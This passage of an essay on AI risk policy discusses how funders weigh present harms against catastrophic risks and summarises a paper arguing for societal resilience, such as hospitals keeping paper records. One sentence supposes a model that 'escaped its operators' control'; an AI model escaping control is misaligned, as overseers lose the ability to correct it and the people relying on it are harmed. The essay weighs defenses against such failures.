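This is fair in principle, but it requires a way to compare the merit of very different projects, and the hospital example shows how much that comparison depends on guesses and on the value of future lives. As they note, technical work on existing systems is also easier to do and assess. A funding committee that tried to judge every project on its merits might therefore favor work on present harms simply because applicants could show results. The Code's procedure has the same problem, although there it gives hacking risks an advantage over risks to democracy.

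In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan shift attention from models to the society around them. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Bommasani also co-wrote the survey of 76 experts, in which all 27 measures were for providers. Resilience covers much of what providers can't supply, such as hospital staff who can work without a model.

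Resilience also requires little agreement about causes. Paper records help a hospital through an outage whether the model failed by accident, was attacked by a criminal or escaped its operators' control. Resilience would help against Kasirzadeh's accumulative route to catastrophe, in which repeated shocks wear a society down. It offers much less protection against a sudden disaster that leaves nobody to recover, so people who fear one are unlikely to accept resilience as a substitute for controls on the models.
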